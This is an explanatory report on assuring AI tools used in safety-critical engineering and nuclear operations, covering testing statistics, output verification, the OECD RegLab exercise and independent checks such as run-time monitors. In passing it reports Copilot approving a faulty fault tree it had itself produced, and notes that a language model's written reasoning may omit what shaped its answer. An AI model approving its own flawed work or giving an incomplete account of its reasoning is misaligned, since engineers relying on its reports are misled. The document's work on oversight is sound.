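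During development, explanations help engineers find faults and learn the model's limits. In operation, the explanation needed depends on the operator's role. A driver who has seconds to take over from an automated system needs to know what the system can no longer do and which actions remain. Explaining its internal logic could slow the driver down. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis has more time and needs to know why the model chose it. After an accident, investigators need to know the root cause and the other situations in which the failure would happen again. The engineer who finds a wrong 80 on the crane girder sheet needs the same information.

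An explanation can be used as evidence in a safety case only if someone shows that it is correct. Delseny and colleagues reported in 2021 that concrete methods for showing this were still lacking. Their list of open challenges included how to measure confidence in an explanation.

Researchers have since made progress on narrow questions, such as whether one value came from a supplied table or whether part of a network affects an answer. But none of their methods can certify that an explanation is complete. In April 2026, ONR summarised research it had commissioned, which found no suitable way yet to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have significant consequences.

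An unproven explanation can still help engineers decide where to look. If it attributes an error to the row for shorter attachments, they can check other attachments near a length limit, and they lose about an hour if the explanation is wrong. An explanation that indicates nothing is wrong is dangerous because people may stop looking. Engineers can therefore use explanations to decide what to test, but the safety case needs other evidence that the result is safe.

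### How much testing can establish

The most direct evidence about an unexplained model is how often it fails. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses the safety requirement as a contract:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every input i

Here M(i) is the system's output for input i. A contains the assumptions about the input, for instance that the weld is of a type listed in Eurocode 3. G is the condition the output must then meet, for instance that the category matches the table. Since nobody can test every input, Burton instead uses a measured failure rate, the share of valid test inputs whose output does not meet G.

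Suppose a company asks the model n questions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can be 95% confident that the rate is below p once this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 tests, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If an engineer needs three minutes to work out the right answer to each question, 30,000 tests take 1,500 hours. One failure raises the required number to about 47,000, and testing must start again for each new version of the model.

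Even at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per weld, a bridge with 200 welds has about a 2% chance of having at least one weld in the wrong category.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are representative of real use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build their method around the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. The overall failure rate is then

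Σ (share of use) × (failure rate for that kind of input)

Suppose the model gets 0.1% of ordinary attachments wrong, but 10% of those close to a length limit. In a test set where 2% of the attachments are close to a limit, the overall error rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 0.3%. On a bridge where 30% of the attachments are close to a limit, the same model gets about 3.1% wrong.

Dong and colleagues also consider whether small changes to an input alter the answer, because a correct answer on one input is weak evidence if the model fails on a nearly identical one. Their method is for classifiers, such as those that guide underwater vehicles. To use it on a language model, an engineer would first have to decide which questions count as nearly identical.

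Representative test data can be hard to find. ONR discussed an AI system that looks for defects in radiographs of nuclear components, and found that good manufacturing leaves few defects to train on. It also leaves few to test on. For text and images, Delseny and colleagues think engineers can sometimes tell when a dataset is unrepresentative, but often can't prove that it is representative.

Another problem in hazard analysis is that experts disagree about the right answers. In the *SAFARI* collection, two engineers agreed on about 90% of the ratings. Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 using ratings that experts dispute in about one case out of ten.

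Burton concludes that measured failure rates will typically not be enough on their own. He would add evidence about the model's specific weaknesses and about how well the surrounding system catches errors. He also notes that a lack of explainability makes the causes of failures harder to analyse. If engineers knew that a model failed mainly near length limits, they could concentrate their tests there instead of spreading 30,000 questions over every kind of weld.

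### Checking every output

A company can check every output of a model instead of showing that the model rarely fails. EASA applied this idea to AI tools in its September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The paper covers when an approved organisation must qualify a tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its intended use. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If the organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

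This is a policy position in a discussion paper, and the details are still to come. The draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

EASA's position is sensible because it lets engineers use an opaque tool for work they can check, provided they check it "fully" and "independently". Looking up all 200 categories in the printed standard meets both conditions. A random sample of 20 isn't a full check, because if four of the 200 are wrong, there is about a 65% chance that the sample contains none of them. Asking a model to review its own work isn't an independent check, as EDF found when Copilot approved an incorrect fault tree it had produced.

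A hazard analysis rarely meets the first condition, because verifying it fully would mean showing that no hazard is missing. Under EASA's wording, a tool that drafts hazard analyses would therefore usually need qualification. Representative tests with agreed answers are also hardest to obtain for this kind of tool.

EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Some invented figures show why. Suppose a model gets 2% of its answers wrong and the engineer who checks them misses 5% of the errors. The share of answers that are wrong and get through is

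0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Suppose a model gets 2% of its answers wrong and the engineer checking them misses 5% of the errors. In 10,000 answers, 10 errors get through. Now suppose the model adds a persuasive explanation and the engineer misses 20% of the errors, which is plausible given the experiments on over-reliance. Then 40 errors get through, and the model's own error rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.5% to bring the number back to 10. An explanation that makes checking easier could have the opposite effect. If a link to the correct table row cuts the engineer's misses to 1%, only two errors get through.

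The multiplication assumes that the engineer is equally likely to catch any of the model's errors. In reality some errors come from an assumption that the model and the engineer share, such as a wrong crane load in the specification. Let e be the model's error rate, s the share of its errors that come from shared assumptions and m the engineer's miss rate for the rest. If the engineer misses every error of the shared kind, the rate that gets through is

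e × [s + (1 − s) × m]

With e = 2%, s = 25% and m = 5%, this is 0.575%, nearly six times the first estimate. More careful checking hardly helps, because even if the engineer caught all the other errors, 0.5% of the answers would still be wrong and undetected. Reducing s requires a check that starts from different information.

### The OECD nuclear exercise

Nuclear specialists worked through a similar problem in the International RegLab Project, run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). The first exercise concerned an AI system that would monitor live data from a power plant for anomalies. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants started with a problem statement, developed a use case and a mock safety case from it, and then examined both in depth over two workshops. The mock case also covered security, environmental protection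 and safeguards, which are measures against the diversion of nuclear material. About 30 regulators, plant licensees, vendors and technologists attended the Toronto workshop in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

In OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants considered explainable AI essential for justifying safety, but concluded that explainability alone is insufficient where the safety stakes are high. They also wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a form that people can quantify and audit. For an anomaly detector, this could mean providing the sensor readings and thresholds behind an alarm, so that an auditor can redo the calculation. A language model's written reasoning would be a poor substitute, since it may leave out what influenced the answer.

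One application the participants discussed was using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. For this, they insisted on defence in depth, meaning several different barriers, so that one failure does not lead to an accident. According to Nuclear News, the options included checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, and using the AI only as a second analysis alongside conventional methods. Participants also suggested verifying the data independently and restricting the AI tightly to the conditions it was trained on.

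The exercise collected expert judgement about a hypothetical system, so it can't show how many errors a physics check would catch. ONR reached compatible conclusions in a separate British project that looked at proposals from industry. It found no fundamental reason why the two proposed image-analysis systems would be incompatible with existing regulation. In some uses, other steps in the workflow would partly make up for the AI's failures. ONR cautions that such narrow systems are easier to validate than multipurpose generative AI.

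Later RegLab exercises will be closer to the work of a design office. OECD NEA (2025) lists the use of AI in developing safety cases and overseeing design among the topics for 2026 and 2027.

### Checks that do not rely on the model

The checks that the nuclear specialists recommend catch different errors, so an engineer has to choose them according to what could go wrong:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
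|---|---|---|
| Independent calculation | Wrong categories, misread clauses, bad arithmetic | A wrong load or missing load case in the specification that both calculations use |
| Physics-based model | Results that break a physical law or fail in simulation | Effects outside the simulated physics, and wrong loads or supports |
| Interpretable model | Outputs that conflict with rules people can read | Cases that the rules do not cover |
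| Run-time limits | Unfamiliar inputs and outputs outside a safe range | Wrong values inside the range, and missing items |

Independent calculation is the strongest check for the crane girder. The second engineer should work from the drawings and the standard before seeing the model's answer. Someone should also trace the loads back to the crane's data sheet, because a calculation that starts from the same load specification would repeat any error in it. A second language model is a weaker check, because it may have been trained on the same lecture handouts as the first.

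**Physics-based models** don't need a record of past failures to detect a problem. Suppose a heater transfers 2,100 kW to water flowing at 10 kg/s. Heating 1 kg of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 kJ, so the water should warm by

2,100 / (10 × 4.2) = 50 °C

If the sensors show a rise of 44 °C and the AI reports normal operation, a reading is wrong or heat is going somewhere else. The check would miss a growing pipe crack that has not yet affected flow or temperature. Argonne National Laboratory has tested a more elaborate tool of this kind, PRO-AID, on an experimental loop. PRO-AID compares plant systems with virtual copies to find faults such as biased sensors, according to KOTA Radio's *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing*.

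Interpretable models can replace the black box, as Rudin recommends, or work alongside it. For example, the fixed severity rule in the *SAFARI* trial has a special case for pedestrians and cyclists. If it treats a motorcycle like any other vehicle, it could underrate the severity of a slow collision with one. People can find that gap by reading the rule, but only if they think to check how it treats motorcycles.

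**Run-time limits** restrict when the system may use the model's output. Delseny and colleagues describe monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data or cases where the model can't distinguish between the possible answers. The system can then hand control to a simple fail-safe module or to a person. The fallback is simpler for a design tool, which can leave the entry blank and let an engineer look up the value.

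Some designs combine a neural network with a conventional component that corrects its errors. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for ACAS X, which advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. ACAS X takes its advice from precalculated data too large to store easily on certified aircraft hardware. Neural networks can compress the data but introduce errors. The hybrid design, called Safety Net, also saves memory but ensures that the compressed data remain correct.

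One way to build such a hybrid is to compare the network with the original table entry by entry and store a correction wherever they differ. The network's output plus the correction then always equals the table entry, so nobody has to explain the network. This method requires a complete table of right answers, which does not exist for a hazard analysis. It also reproduces any mistake in the original table.

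### Finding what is missing

Omissions are hard to catch with any of these checks because each check usually starts from an item that someone has already written down. An engineer can recalculate every load case on the sheet without noticing that the earthquake case is missing. A physics model can simulate an earthquake accurately, but only if someone specifies one.

AI tools can also produce documents much faster than people can review them. In a demonstration for the US Department of Energy, an AI tool wrote a 208-page chapter of a nuclear licence application in about a day. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that a team would typically need four to six weeks, and that an expert reviewer found the result consistent with a "Revision 0 document", a first version. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, argues in *Ban the Use of AI in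 the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* that generative AI makes licensing mistakes more likely. Which side is right will depend largely on how much of the saved time goes into checking. A team that spends weeks writing a chapter also has more chances to notice what is missing.

Running the model repeatedly can reveal some omissions. Delseny and colleagues mention the rarefaction curve, a method from ecology in which researchers keep sampling a habitat until they stop finding new species. Suppose a model's first hazard analysis lists 30 real hazards, a second run adds 8, a third adds 2 and a fourth adds none. The curve has levelled off at 40, which could mean that the list is nearly complete or that every run misses the same hazards.

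A second team can help distinguish these possibilities by preparing its own list before it sees the model's. Suppose the team finds 25 hazards, 20 of which are among the model's 40. The model has missed 5 of the team's 25, or 20%. If it missed the same share of all hazards, there would be about 40/0.8 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 45, so about five would be on neither list.

The estimate assumes that finding a hazard on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. Engineers and models that learned from the same handbooks will tend to miss the same hazards, so the true number is probably higher than five. The team would do better to include people with different knowledge of the plant, such as the maintenance crew.
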